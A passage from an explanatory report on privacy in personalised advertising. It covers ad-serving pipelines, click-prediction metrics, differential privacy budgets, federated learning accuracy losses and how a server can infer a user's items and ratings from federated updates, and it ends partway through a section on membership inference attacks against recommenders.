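# Personalised advertising without collecting personal data: local training, encryption and what they cost in accuracy

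## How are ads matched to a person, and where does the data go?

Personalised advertising means choosing which ad to show a person based on information about them, such as what they have read, bought and clicked, where they are, and how old they appear to be. The companies that run it, including Meta, Google, Alibaba and the French firm Criteo, depend on click prediction, which is estimating the probability that a given person will click a given ad in a given place. To train and run their prediction models, they normally copy records of people's behaviour to their own servers.

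That copying has become harder. *CriteoPrivateAds* (Sebbar, Odic and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to 2017, when Apple began to limit tracking across websites in its Safari browser. Mozilla did the same in Firefox a year later, and since April 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask people before tracking them across other apps. Researchers and advertising companies have developed methods that leave the data on the phone or in the browser, or that let a server compute with data it cannot read. The baseline for judging them is the ordinary system, in which the server reads everything.

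### The path of one ad request

When a person opens a shopping app with a free ad slot, the app sends a request to the ad server, the system that picks the ad. The server has to respond almost at once. Meta (2026) puts the response time of its ad ranking model at around 100 milliseconds. No large model can score every available ad in that time, so the server narrows the choice in stages, starting with models that need little computation and ending with those that need the most. *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence as retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking, which together reduce as many as billions of candidates to the tens that a person sees.

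Retrieval is a rough first selection of ads. Meta (2024) reports that this stage reduces tens of millions of ads to a few thousand. In the Alibaba system that Liu and colleagues built, retrieval is fast because the server computes a short list of numbers for each ad ahead of time and stores it in an index. When a request arrives, the server computes only the part that depends on the person and scores a small part of the index. Even this stage relies heavily on personal data. The model uses the person's profile, the context of the request and the last 100 items the person clicked. Of the 280 features in each training record, 200 described the person or the situation and 80 described the ad.

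Pre-ranking trims the list again. *OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a live Alibaba system in which up to 16,000 ads enter this stage. One layer of a neural network scores them all, about 2,000 continue through the remaining layers, and 400 go on to ranking. The system also searches the person's lifelong record of behaviour for entries related to each candidate ad, so the server must have access to the full history.

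The ranking stage runs the most elaborate model on the remaining ads. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) lists a person's activity history and location among the inputs of the central model behind the company's ads. An auction then chooses which ad to show. In its simplest form, the server multiplies each ad's predicted click probability by the advertiser's bid per click, and the ad with the highest product wins. Instagram also factors in a score for the ad's quality. Afterwards, the app reports to the server whether the person clicked, the advertiser may report a purchase, and both reports become new training examples. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *PriCoRec* that in standard deployments all of this computation happens in the cloud and the device receives only the final result.

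### Who receives the data

On Facebook or Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, one company owns the app, the models and the auction, so the detailed records go mainly to that company. Many ads on independent websites and apps are sold through real-time bidding, an auction among outside buyers that takes place while the page loads. This sends the data to many more companies.

*What is Real-Time Bidding*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, describes how data about a person reaches ad buyers. A supply-side platform, which sells ad space for the publisher, sends an exchange a bid request that can contain device identifiers, an IP address, a postcode, GPS location and browsing history. The exchange broadcasts the request to several demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers and use the data to decide whether to bid. Google's *OpenRTB Integration*, a technical guide for buyers, explains that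 the publisher can supply its own hashed or encrypted identifier when the usual device and cookie identifiers are missing. This identifier still supports targeting by interest.

The number of companies that receive a request is uncertain. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, write of potentially dozens of bidders, of which only the winner uses the data to show an ad. The campaign group EFF writes of thousands of potential advertisers. Both figures could be right, since one buying platform acts for many advertisers. More importantly, both say that a company that receives a request can keep its contents whether or not it buys the ad space. The Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes a data broker that bid in such auctions and kept the phone's advertising identifier, the time and, where the owner had location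 sharing on, the precise location. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla did so even for auctions it lost, against the exchanges' rules.

### How a click prediction model works

Most inputs to a click prediction model are categories, such as the ad's identity, the type of product, the city and the last items viewed. A neural network works on numbers, so the model starts from an embedding table, which stores a learned list of numbers for each ad, item or category. A prediction then takes three steps.

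1. The model looks up the list for every category in the input. Alibaba's retrieval model uses 32 numbers per feature, and it sorts numerical inputs into ranges first so that each range becomes a category too.
2. It feeds the lists through the layers of a neural network, which can pick up combinations, for instance that people who have just looked at tents tend to click on sleeping bags.
3. The last layer produces a single number z, and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns it into a probability. A z of −4.4 gives 1.2%.

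Training repeats these steps on past ad displays whose outcome the company knows, adjusting the table and the network to bring the predictions closer to the outcomes. Each example changes only the table rows it used, so the pattern of changed rows can show which items a person interacted with.

The embedding table is much larger than the rest of the network. Alibaba's sample contained 50 million different ads, and at 32 numbers each, their identities alone would take 1.6 billion numbers to store. Meta's GEM has trillions of parameters in its embeddings and billions in the rest of the model. Even at one byte per number, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, which is too much to send to an ordinary phone.

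### AUC, log loss and calibration

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC loss is 1 minus AUC. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (Denison, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google researchers, reports an AUC loss of 0.1943 for a model trained without privacy protection on a public Criteo dataset, so the model misorders about 19 in 100 such pairs. The study reports the effect of privacy protection on accuracy as a percentage increase in AUC loss, which looks larger than the same change in AUC. For example, a 10% increase from 0.1943 lowers AUC from 0.806 to 0.786.

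The pairs used to calculate AUC normally mix different people, so a model can get part of its AUC by recognising who clicks a lot. Liu and colleagues' *PriCoRec* experiments use a version that compares ads only within each person's list, which is closer to choosing an ad for someone.

Log loss measures how closely the predicted click probabilities match what happened. If the model gives a click probability p, the loss is −ln p when the person clicks and −ln(1 − p) when they don't. The reported figure is the average over all displays. For an ad that was clicked, a prediction of 1.2% gives a loss of 4.42, and a prediction of 50% gives 0.69. Denison and colleagues train their click model by minimising log loss.

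A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so about 1.2% of the displays to which it assigns a 1.2% chance of a click should end in one. AUC does not measure calibration. Multiplying all of a calibrated model's predictions by 1.2 would make them too high, but it would not change the order of the ads or the AUC.

An inflated prediction does change the bid. If a click is worth 2 dollars to an advertiser and the true click probability is 1%, each display is worth 2 cents, or 20 dollars per thousand. If a model predicts 1.2%, a buyer who pays per display will offer 24 dollars per thousand, which is 20% too much. The error can also make the platform choose the wrong ad in auctions where the winner pays only when someone clicks, the kind that *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2021) analyses. A rival ad with the same value per click and a correctly predicted rate of 1.1%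 is worth 22 dollars per thousand displays, but it loses to the ad with the inflated estimate. Yet predicting 1.2% throughout when the true rate is 1% raises the average log loss by only about 0.3%. A privacy method can therefore have little effect on either common measure and still distort what advertisers pay.

Calibration is also hard to achieve. In *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, McMahan and Muralidharan (2012) point out that the predictions determine which ads people see, and so which outcomes the company can observe. Correcting the predictions changes the next round of data, and under some auction rules calibration is impossible. Research datasets can add another problem. Criteo removed many unclicked displays from its public dataset, which leaves a click rate of 36%. To recover realistic results, Sebbar and colleagues give each unclicked display extra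 weight when they evaluate a model. If the real click rate is 1%, their formula gives a weight of about 56.

Not every stage needs calibrated numbers. Kou and colleagues train their pre-ranking score to reproduce the order of the later stage rather than to estimate click probability. An error in scale that affects all ads alike does little damage in a shortlist, but much more where the number is used to set a price.

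### Where data can escape, and to whom

Data can leak during training, while the system chooses the ad, and when someone reports the result. A method that prevents one of these leaks may not prevent the others. In an ordinary system, the four observers that matter can learn roughly the following at each point.

| Observer | Training | Choosing the ad | Reporting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad server | Records of behaviour and clicks | The person's profile, the context and the winning ad | Clicks and purchases, tied to an identifier |
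| Advertiser or its buying platform | Its own customer records, plus any it receives from partners | The bid request, even if it loses | Which visitor came from which ad, and what they bought |
| Publisher | Its own visitors' behaviour | Often the ad on its page | Clicks and payments for its space |
| Anyone holding the finished model | Whatever its numbers reveal about the training examples | Nothing further | Nothing further |

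Denison and colleagues warn that the weights of a model trained without protection could reveal people's browsing history. This risk, in the last row, is easy to overlook because a model looks like a summary. The reporting column also carries a risk. If an advertiser aims an ad only at people with a certain illness, it learns something about a visitor who clicks, even when no profile was shared.

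The ads a person sees can also reveal information about them to parties not listed in the table. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 435,000 ad displays seen by 891 Australian Facebook users, who had volunteered to share them through a browser extension with the Australian Ad Observatory, a citizen science project. Given only the ads, an off-the-shelf language model inferred attributes such as education, employment status and party preference better than guesses from census figures. It matched or exceeded human judges at 1/223 of the cost, and single browsing sessions were enough for useful profiles. The participants were volunteers from one country, so the model may not be as accurate for other groups. But a malicious extension could see the same ads, and hiding the profile from the ad server would not prevent this, because a personalised ad still has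 to appear on the screen.

### Four kinds of protection

The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* distinguishes input privacy, which protects data while a computation runs, from output privacy, which limits what can be learned from the result. Homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments provide input privacy, and differential privacy provides output privacy. Federated learning needs to be combined with techniques of both kinds.

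In federated learning, each device trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model to a server, which combines them with those from other devices. The raw data stays on the device, but the changes can still contain information about it.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on data without decrypting it. The server can add up or score encrypted values and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can decrypt. This takes much more computation than working with unencrypted data.

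A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that proves which program it runs and hides the data from the machine's owner. It works on readable data, so it needs far less computing power than homomorphic encryption, but users must trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change what a company publishes, and designers meet it by adding noise. They can add the noise on each device before anything leaves it (local noise) or once to the combined result (central noise). The central approach needs less noise but requires a trusted party to add it. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model under this limit, adds noise at every training step.

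### What epsilon permits

Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a randomised procedure M, such as a training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy requires that no result become much more likely because one record is present. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets the factor by which the likelihood may rise, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that factor. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide from Google, recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of records. Denison and colleagues set δ equal to that fraction, which is common but looser.

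For example, a phone might report whether its owner clicked on an ad, giving the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. A "yes" is then about 2.7 times as likely from someone who clicked as from someone who did not. Since 2.7 is about e^1, the report has an epsilon of about 1.

The usual privacy test for a trained model is whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the highest certainty the attacker can reach when δ is zero. This maximum depends on epsilon and on how certain the attacker was beforehand.

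| Epsilon | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At a privacy budget of 0.5 or 1, an attacker remains quite unsure whether a record is in the data. At 10, the formula allows near certainty, even about a record the attacker initially thought unlikely to be there. *How to DP-fy ML* nevertheless calls budgets up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable, and anything above that weak or worthless. The case for tolerating 10 is empirical. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) starts from the observation that large budgets do stop realistic attacks. Part of the explanation is that the formula guards against an attacker who may know every other record, and real attackers rarely know that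 much. A budget of 10 can therefore reasonably be expected to stop known attacks, but it guarantees very little.

To interpret an epsilon, one also needs to know what counts as a record. In Denison and colleagues' click experiments, a record is one training example, and a person may contribute many. The guarantee for the whole person weakens in proportion to the number of examples they contribute. Someone with 20 displays in the data, each protected at an epsilon of 0.5, has a personal epsilon of 10, and δ grows even faster. Reusing the same data also weakens the guarantee, since under the basic composition rule the privacy budgets of successive training runs add up.

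## How is an ad model trained on users' devices, and how much accuracy is lost?

Federated learning usually combines the devices' changes to the model by federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. This method can train the same kinds of neural network that advertising companies train on their own servers. The model's accuracy depends largely on how much data each person has and how much the model relies on its embedding table.

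### One round of federated averaging

Training starts from a model filled with random numbers and proceeds in rounds.

1. The server picks some of the available devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own examples, going through them once or a few times.
3. Each device sends its changed model back.
4. The server averages the models, giving each a weight in proportion to the number of examples behind it. The average is the starting point for the next round.

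If device k has n_k examples and returns the model w_k, and the devices in the round have n examples between them, the new model is

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k.

Take a model with a single number, currently 0.50, and three phones.

| Phone | Examples | Value after local training | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 30 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| C | 60 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

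The new value is 0.51. Phone A's value is much higher, but phone C's is lower and gets more weight because phone C has six times as many examples. A plain average of the three phones' values would have been 0.63.

Now suppose the number belongs to the embedding table's row for one particular ad, which only phone A's owner has seen. Phones B and C have no data on that ad, so they return 0.50 unchanged. The average is then 0.54, so the row moves by a tenth of the change that phone A computed, whereas in a data centre it would have received the whole change. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (Tertulino and Almeida, 2025) derives this dilution for a tutoring system with 115 devices in a round, where a row that only one device uses moves by roughly 1/115 of that device's change. One remedy is to average each row over only the devices that used it, which gives 0.90 here.

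### Why uneven data slows or biases training

A company that holds all the records can shuffle them, so that each training step uses records from a mix of people. But a phone has only one person's records, and that person may click only on sports equipment or never click at all. *FedEve* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this disturbs federated averaging.

Client drift happens within a round, when a device trains for many steps and moves towards the model that best suits its owner. The average of these personal best models is generally not the best model overall. Suppose two phones have equally many examples, and the loss is (w − 1)² on phone A and 9w² on phone B. The best value of w is 1 for A and 0 for B, which average to 0.5. But the sum of the losses is smallest at w = 0.1, where it is 0.9, compared with 2.5 at w = 0.5. If each phone took only one small step per round,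 repeated averaging would end up at 0.1, but it would need many more rounds and so more traffic.

Period drift happens between rounds. A server with millions of devices uses only a small group in each round, and that group may differ from the population. If one round includes mostly football fans and the next mostly new parents, training adjusts the model to fit the first group and then the second.

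Shen and colleagues tested the two kinds of drift separately and together in image-recognition experiments. When the data was extremely uneven, client drift alone did little harm, period drift alone made training unstable, and the combination was worst. On a set of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, federated averaging was 83.6% accurate with mildly uneven data and 73.2% accurate with extremely uneven data. When the data was split by writer, increasing local training from one pass to five lowered average accuracy from 82.5% to 66.4%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so some runs must have failed outright.

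There are several corrections. FedProx adds a penalty to each device's loss, (μ/2) × ‖w − w_server‖², which keeps the local model close to the one the server sent. FedEve works on the server instead. It keeps a running average M of past updates as a prediction of the next one, and blends this with the update Δ that the devices produce:

M_new = M + G × (Δ − M).

The factor G lies between 0 and 1. It grows when past updates have predicted poorly and shrinks when the updates from the devices in the round differ from one another.

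Shen and colleagues also tested these methods on film ratings from 6,040 people, treating the ratings as clicks and using a click prediction model that originated at Alibaba. AUC was 0.763 with plain federated averaging, 0.782 with FedProx and 0.797 with FedEve, so changing the averaging method alone raised it by up to 0.034. They did not train the model centrally, so it is unclear how much accuracy FedEve still lost compared with central training.

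Training can also be biased towards some users. Weighting each device by its number of examples favours heavy users, and a system may train only on devices with enough battery, memory and stored data. The resulting model fits people with newer devices and long histories better than it fits everyone else.

### AdFL: training in the browser on a real website

*AdFL* (Alemari, Sen and Borcea, 2026) tested federated averaging with ad data from a website that has about 40,000 visitors a day. The publisher's page loads scripts into the browser, so visitors don't need to install anything. The scripts record each ad that appears, along with details of the ad, the page, the visit and the device. Each browser trains a small neural network on its own records, and the publisher's server averages the results.

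The network predicts viewability, meaning whether an ad will be on screen in a way that counts as seen under an industry definition, not whether the visitor will click on it. An ad normally stays in its slot for 30 seconds, but the page can replace it sooner if the model predicts that the visitor will not see it. AdFL thus changes how long an ad stays up but leaves the auction unchanged. The page still announces each slot to bidders, and the winning ad still arrives with tracking scripts from the advertiser and the ad server. Keeping the training data in the browser does not stop those companies from collecting data.

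The table gives the main results, from ten days of data. AUC is in percent, so 87.36 means 0.8736.

| Visitors | Noise | Centralised AUC | Federated AUC | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 87.49 | 84.44 | Up to 100 |
| 50 | None | 89.19 | 87.36 | 123 |
| 100 | None | Not reported | 82.96 | 212 |
| 500 | None | Not reported | 80.78 | 252 |
| 50 | Epsilon 1 | Not reported | 80.33 | 263 |
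| 50 | Epsilon 0.5 | Not reported | 79.74 | 180 |
| 50 | Epsilon 0.1 | Not reported | 78.59 | 117 |

Federated training lowered AUC by 3.05 points with 10 visitors and 1.83 points with 50, increasing AUC loss by 24% and 17% respectively. These would be large drops for click prediction. *FedUD* (2024), a study of click prediction across platforms, cites earlier work in which a gain of 0.2 points accompanied about 3% more clicks on a live system. But the relation between AUC and clicks varies between systems, and the model here predicts viewability rather than clicks.

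It is unclear how much of the drop to 80.78 with 500 visitors comes from federated training, because Alemari and colleagues report no centralised result for this group. They ranked visitors by how much data they had and took the top of the list, so each larger group includes people with fewer records, down to 50 ads per person. Having less data per person would probably hurt a centralised model as well.

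The researchers expect a real deployment to resemble the 50-visitor result, because browsers would collect data for longer than ten days. A separate 30-day dataset gave better results, and the highest federated AUC in the study is 92.59. But 500 visitors are less than 0.3% of the roughly 180,000 different people who visit the site each week. Occasional visitors may never build up 50 records, and the experiments provide little evidence about them.

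Training and prediction put little load on the devices. A prediction took 2.1 milliseconds on a Windows computer and 6.3 milliseconds on a Samsung S21 phone. With 374 stored ads, a local training round took less than half a second on both. The scripts used about 50 MB of memory at first. After training and prediction, they used 199 MB on the phone and 232 MB on the computer.

Network traffic is a bigger burden. The model has 330,000 parameters and takes up about 1.5 MB, so downloading and returning it uses about 3 MB per round, or about 370 MB per visitor over 123 rounds. These estimates may be somewhat high, since the totals in the noise experiments work out to 2 MB per visitor per round. Alemari and colleagues expect a visitor to complete about a dozen rounds per session, which spreads the traffic over many visits.

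These overheads are acceptable only because the model is tiny. At four bytes per number, the ad identities alone in Alibaba's retrieval model would require transferring 6.4 gigabytes in each direction every round.

A server could infer things about visitors from the models their browsers send, so Alemari and colleagues added noise to protect those models. AUC fell from 87.36 to between 78.59 and 80.33 (last three rows of the table). This drop of 7 to 9 points, which they call modest, is four to five times the drop from federated training alone in the same group.

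The paper also describes epsilon 0.1 as the lower noise level and epsilon 1 as the higher, the reverse of the usual meaning. Its results fit the usual meaning, since AUC rises with epsilon. Its conclusion that more noise requires more rounds depends on the reversed labels. With the labels corrected, the run with the most noise stopped after 117 rounds and the run with the least stopped after 263.

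AdFL also does not state whether epsilon covers one round or the whole of training. If it covers one round, the basic composition rule gives a total of 11.7 for the strictest setting and 263 for the loosest. Even 11.7 would guarantee very little privacy. The noise test is therefore better evidence that noise reduces a small federated model's accuracy than of how much protection the noise provides.

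### Federated models that predict clicks

Some of the early research on ad clicks dealt with data spread across platforms rather than phones. *FedCTR* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) predicted clicks on ads in a news website from people's search queries and the web pages they had visited. When someone opens the news site, the ad platform sends that person's identifier to a coordinating server, which requests a summary of the person's records from each platform, such as a search engine. Each platform sends its summary as a list of numbers, so the queries themselves never leave the search engine. The server merges the lists, and the ad platform uses the result to score ads. In training, corrections to the models travel back along the same route.

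The data covered 100,000 people over three months, with 345,264 clicks and the same number of unclicked displays. FedCTR reached an AUC of 64.54. The best competing model scored 61.44 with the ad platform's data alone and 63.39 with all the data pooled in one place. FedCTR therefore beat a centralised model, but the two were different neural networks. Wu and colleagues did not report a centralised version of their own network, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy was lost through federation. The result does support their other claim, that search and browsing data help to predict ad clicks. The design gives limited privacy protection, because it depends on an identifier that all the platforms share, and each platform keeps its full records of the person.

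*Federated Cross-Domain Click-Through Rate Prediction With Large Language Model Augmentation* (2025), a newer study, has the same problem. It uses a person's history with one kind of product, such as books, to help predict interest in another, such as films. The data are Amazon ratings, with every rating counted as a click. The federated system beat its best rival by 3% to 10% on a score that rewards placing the right item near the top of a list, and several of the rivals were centralised. But the system also used a language model, Llama 2, which the rivals did not have, to describe items and people and to invent additional interactions for training. It sends the person's history to the language model in a prompt through an API, so the history leaves the device if another company runs that model.

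The weakest evidence comes from Li, Lin and Zhang's *A Privacy-Preserving Framework for Advertising Personalization Incorporating Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (July 2025). It presents a system for recommending ads and reports an accuracy of 91.7%, against 88.6% for plain federated averaging. These figures come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, divided among 10 simulated devices. MNIST contains no ads, clicks or personal preferences, and the correct label for a digit is the same for every user, so the figures don't measure how well the system recommends ads. Accuracy would be a poor measure for clicks in any case. If people click on 1% of displays, a model that always predicts "no click" is right 99% of the time.

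### The same model trained both ways

Researchers have to train the same model on the same dataset both centrally and with federated learning, and tune both versions with similar care, to isolate the accuracy lost to federation. Tertulino and Almeida did this in the November 2026 version of their study, using records from an online tutoring system rather than ad data. Their model predicts whether a student will master a skill from a few summary statistics and an embedding for each student and each skill. They treated each of 1,159 students as a separate device.

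The centralised model reached an AUC of 0.788 and the federated one 0.777, a loss of 1.1 points. Given the chance involved in which students were in the test, the loss could plausibly be between 0.4 and 1.9 points. It came from the embeddings, since both versions scored 0.779 without them. With embeddings as the only input, the centralised model still scored 0.779, but the federated one fell to 0.705.

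The cause is the dilution described earlier. A student's row changes only when that student's device takes part, and then only slightly. When the researchers turned off weight decay, a routine that shrinks unused numbers towards zero, student rows with an initial length of 5.6 moved by 0.01 in 1,000 rounds. Centralised training moved them by 2.5 within a few passes over the data. The untrained rows stayed random and acted as noise, and AUC fell to 0.731. An earlier set of training settings did even worse, with an AUC of 0.775 in centralised training and 0.630 in federated training. A careless comparison can therefore make federated training appear to lose many times more accuracy than it does.

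Averaging each row only over the devices that used it trained the student rows but did not improve predictions on the test data. The typical student had nine training examples, too few for the model to learn much about that student beyond what the summary statistics already showed.

The loss was much smaller when the researchers compared skills within each student. This version of AUC was 0.734 for the federated model and 0.736 for the centralised one, and both ranked the same skill first for 89% of students. That is encouraging for choosing among ads for one person. But an ad auction also needs calibrated probabilities, which AUC does not measure. One FedProx variant had an AUC of 0.775, close to the others, but was seriously miscalibrated. It gave every student–skill pair more than a 50% chance of success, when the real success rate was 64%.

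Advertising would probably lose more than about one point of accuracy. The tutoring data has 121 skills, and many students practise each one, so the skill rows are trained regularly. With Alibaba's 50 million ads, most rows would receive updates from very few phones in any round, much like the student rows that barely changed.

Studies of films, music and videos find larger losses, but they contradict one another. *Beyond Personalization* (2025) compares a standard recommendation model, matrix factorisation, with its federated version. It hides one item from each person's history and counts how often the model places that item in its top ten. The centralised model did so 60.9% of the time for films and 84.4% for music, compared with 48.8% and 58.4% for the federated version. Methods that let each device keep its own adjustments to the item embeddings did much better, and often outperformed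 the centralised models.

Li, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Semantic Residuals for Multimodal Recommendation*, tested two of the same methods, PFedRec and FedRAP, and found the opposite.

| Model | Hidden film in top 10, larger MovieLens set (*Beyond Personalization*) | Hidden film in top 50, smaller MovieLens set (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Best centralised model | 66.8% | 22.7% |
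| Plain federated model | 48.8% | 6.3% |
| PFedRec | 66.1% | 1.6% |
| FedRAP | 86.6% | 1.7% |

A random list of 50 of the 3,650 films in the smaller dataset would include the hidden film 1.4% of the time, so PFedRec and FedRAP barely beat chance there. On a dataset of dance videos, they did slightly worse than chance. These results look more like failed training than an unavoidable loss of accuracy from keeping data on the device. The centralised models in that study also had the advantage of using the items' text and images.

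The high scores are suspicious too. The method in *Beyond Personalization* puts the hidden film in the top ten for 99.9% of people on one dataset, which suggests an easy test or leaked information more than an almost perfect grasp of taste. Test difficulty varies a lot. Li and colleagues rank the hidden item against the whole catalogue, whereas Shen and colleagues rank it against only 99 others. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that there is no common benchmark and that published code differs in its training settings and how it divides the data. Until these are standardised, claims that federated training beats centralised training deserve little weight unless both use the same model.

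Trials with real users have not settled how much accuracy federated training loses. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a federated recommender for 53 days with 22 participants and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. The click rate was 65.37% with personalised ranking and 62.07% with a more varied ranking. The system worked in daily use, but both rankings came from it, so the trial provides no comparison with a centralised system.

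Li and colleagues also recovered much of the lost accuracy with an add-on called SERA. It uses a small shared network on the server to turn each item's text and images into a list of numbers. The phone combines the lists for the items its owner has used, compares the result with each candidate's list, and raises or lowers the candidate's score according to the similarity. SERA caps this adjustment, so it can reorder only items whose original scores were fairly close. Since everyone's data trains the same network, an item with few interactions no longer depends entirely on its own barely trained row.

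With SERA, PFedRec's figure for dance videos rose from 2.5% to 22.6%, close to the best centralised model's 24.6%. On the other three datasets with more than 1,000 items, the best federated result was still 24% to 48% below the best centralised one. Li and colleagues did not test the method on ads, but describing ads by their content is a plausible way to reduce the loss of accuracy in advertising, because ads also have text and images, and a new ad has few clicks to learn from.

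## What can a server learn from the updates alone?

An embedding row that only one phone trains reduces the model's accuracy and reveals what the phone's owner has been looking at. In plain federated averaging, the server receives each device's update separately and in readable form. It also has the model it sent out, so it can subtract that model from the update to find exactly what the device changed. Most research on this problem assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but extracts as much information as it can from what it receives.

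### The changed rows give away the items

Training a language model on a person's text changes only the embedding rows for the words it contains, so the server can tell from the changed rows which words the person used, as *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) describes. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) calls this leak "shallow" because the words come out unordered, which makes the sentence hard to rebuild. Order matters much less in shopping and advertising, where an unordered list of the products someone looked at is already sensitive.

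Take a small click model with six ads. Each ad has a row of two numbers, and each person has two private numbers that never leave the phone. The model multiplies the ad's numbers by the person's, adds the two products and turns the sum into a click probability with the logistic function. Suppose that every row starts at zero, so every predicted probability is 50%. The owner of phone A, whose private numbers are 0.4 and −0.2, has seen three ads and clicked one. In one training step with a step size of 1, each of those three rows changes by

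(y − p) × the private numbers,

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

| Ad | On phone A | Change in the ad's row |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | Shown, not clicked | −0.2, +0.1 |
| Running shoes | Not shown | 0, 0 |
| Debt advice | Shown and clicked | +0.2, −0.1 |
| Pushchair | Not shown | 0, 0 |
| Hearing aid | Not shown | 0, 0 |
| Car insurance | Shown, not clicked | −0.2, +0.1 |

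The server sees only the last column, but the three rows that changed are for the three ads the owner saw. The row for debt advice moved in the opposite direction to the other two, so its outcome was different. Since people click far fewer ads than they see, this was probably the ad the owner clicked. In a model with more layers, clicked and unclicked rows don't separate this neatly, but the server can see which rows changed just as easily.

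An ad server that chose the ads already knows which ones it showed. Federated training is supposed to hide the clicks from it, so the direction of each change in an update matters more to it than the list of what changed.

Large embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each product, create a further leak. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes work with Alibaba on recommendations for Taobao, which had roughly two billion products. At 18 numbers per product, the table takes up about 134 gigabytes. A person whose history covers 100 products needs only 100 of those rows, so each phone downloads and returns only the part of the model it uses, which was 1.99% of the whole in the paper's test. But the phone has to name the products to request their rows, so the server gets the list before training starts. The paper therefore adds a protocol that gives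 each phone some deniability about which rows it needs.

### How two updates reveal a rating

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, gave an early proof that updates can reveal exact ratings as well as the items a person rated. Matrix factorisation predicts a rating from a private list of numbers u for the person and a public list v_j for item j. It multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products, written u·v_j. The person's true rating r_j stays on the phone, which sends the server

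G_j = u × (r_j − u·v_j).

The bracket is the prediction error, a single number, so G_j has the same proportions as u. If the second number in G_j is three times the first, the same is true of u. After one update, the server therefore lacks only the overall scale of u, which it can calculate using a second update.

1. Let u_k be one of the private numbers. The prediction error for item j is G_jk / u_k, so the server can write every error in terms of this one unknown.
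2. The errors determine how the phone adjusts its private list before the next round. With c as the step size, the new value is u′_k = u_k + (c / u_k) × Σ v_jk G_jk, summed over the rated items.
3. The rating itself does not change between rounds, so both updates must give the same value: G_jk / u_k + u·v_j = G′_jk / u′_k + u′·v′_j. This is one equation with one unknown, and the server can solve it numerically.
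4. Putting u back into the first formula gives the rating of every item.

Suppose each list has only one number, the film's public number and the person's private number are both 1, and the person gave the film 3 stars. The model predicts 1 × 1 = 1, so the error is 2. The phone sends the error times the private number, which is also 2. The server cannot yet tell what the rating was, because a private number of 0.59 with 4 stars, or 0.44 with 5 stars, would also give about 2.

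Before the next round, the phone raises its private number by 0.1 × 2, to 1.2, and the server publishes a new number for the film, 1.25. The prediction is now 1.5, the error is 1.5 and the phone sends 1.8. If the rating had been 4 or 5 stars, the phone would have sent about 2.6 or 3.5, so only 3 stars fits both updates.

The proof assumes that the phone takes a single training step per round and takes part in two successive rounds. Chai and colleagues did not measure how well the method works on real users. Experiments in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the updates need not be successive. The attack, which targets federated recommenders, combines several updates from one person to make up for not seeing the private list. Combining updates still helped when they were up to 230 training steps apart. The attack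 worked best early in training and got worse as the model settled, probably because smaller errors produce smaller changes.

Chai and colleagues proposed encrypting the updates, but if a phone sends encrypted rows only for the films its owner rated, the server can still tell which films those are. The phone can prevent this by sending a row for every film, with encrypted zeros for films the owner didn't rate, but this takes more computation.

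### What attacks on recommenders have recovered

Many recommenders learn from whether a person used an item, not from ratings. The phone then also trains on randomly chosen items its owner never used, to give the model negative examples. These items act as decoys in the list of changed rows. In *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a server could tell the real items from the decoys, with four decoys for each real item.

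In the experiments, the server received one person's updated item rows and had the training settings, including the share of decoys. It had no access to the private user numbers or any of the person's history. It guessed which items were real, trained a copy of the model on that guess and compared the result with the rows the phone had sent.

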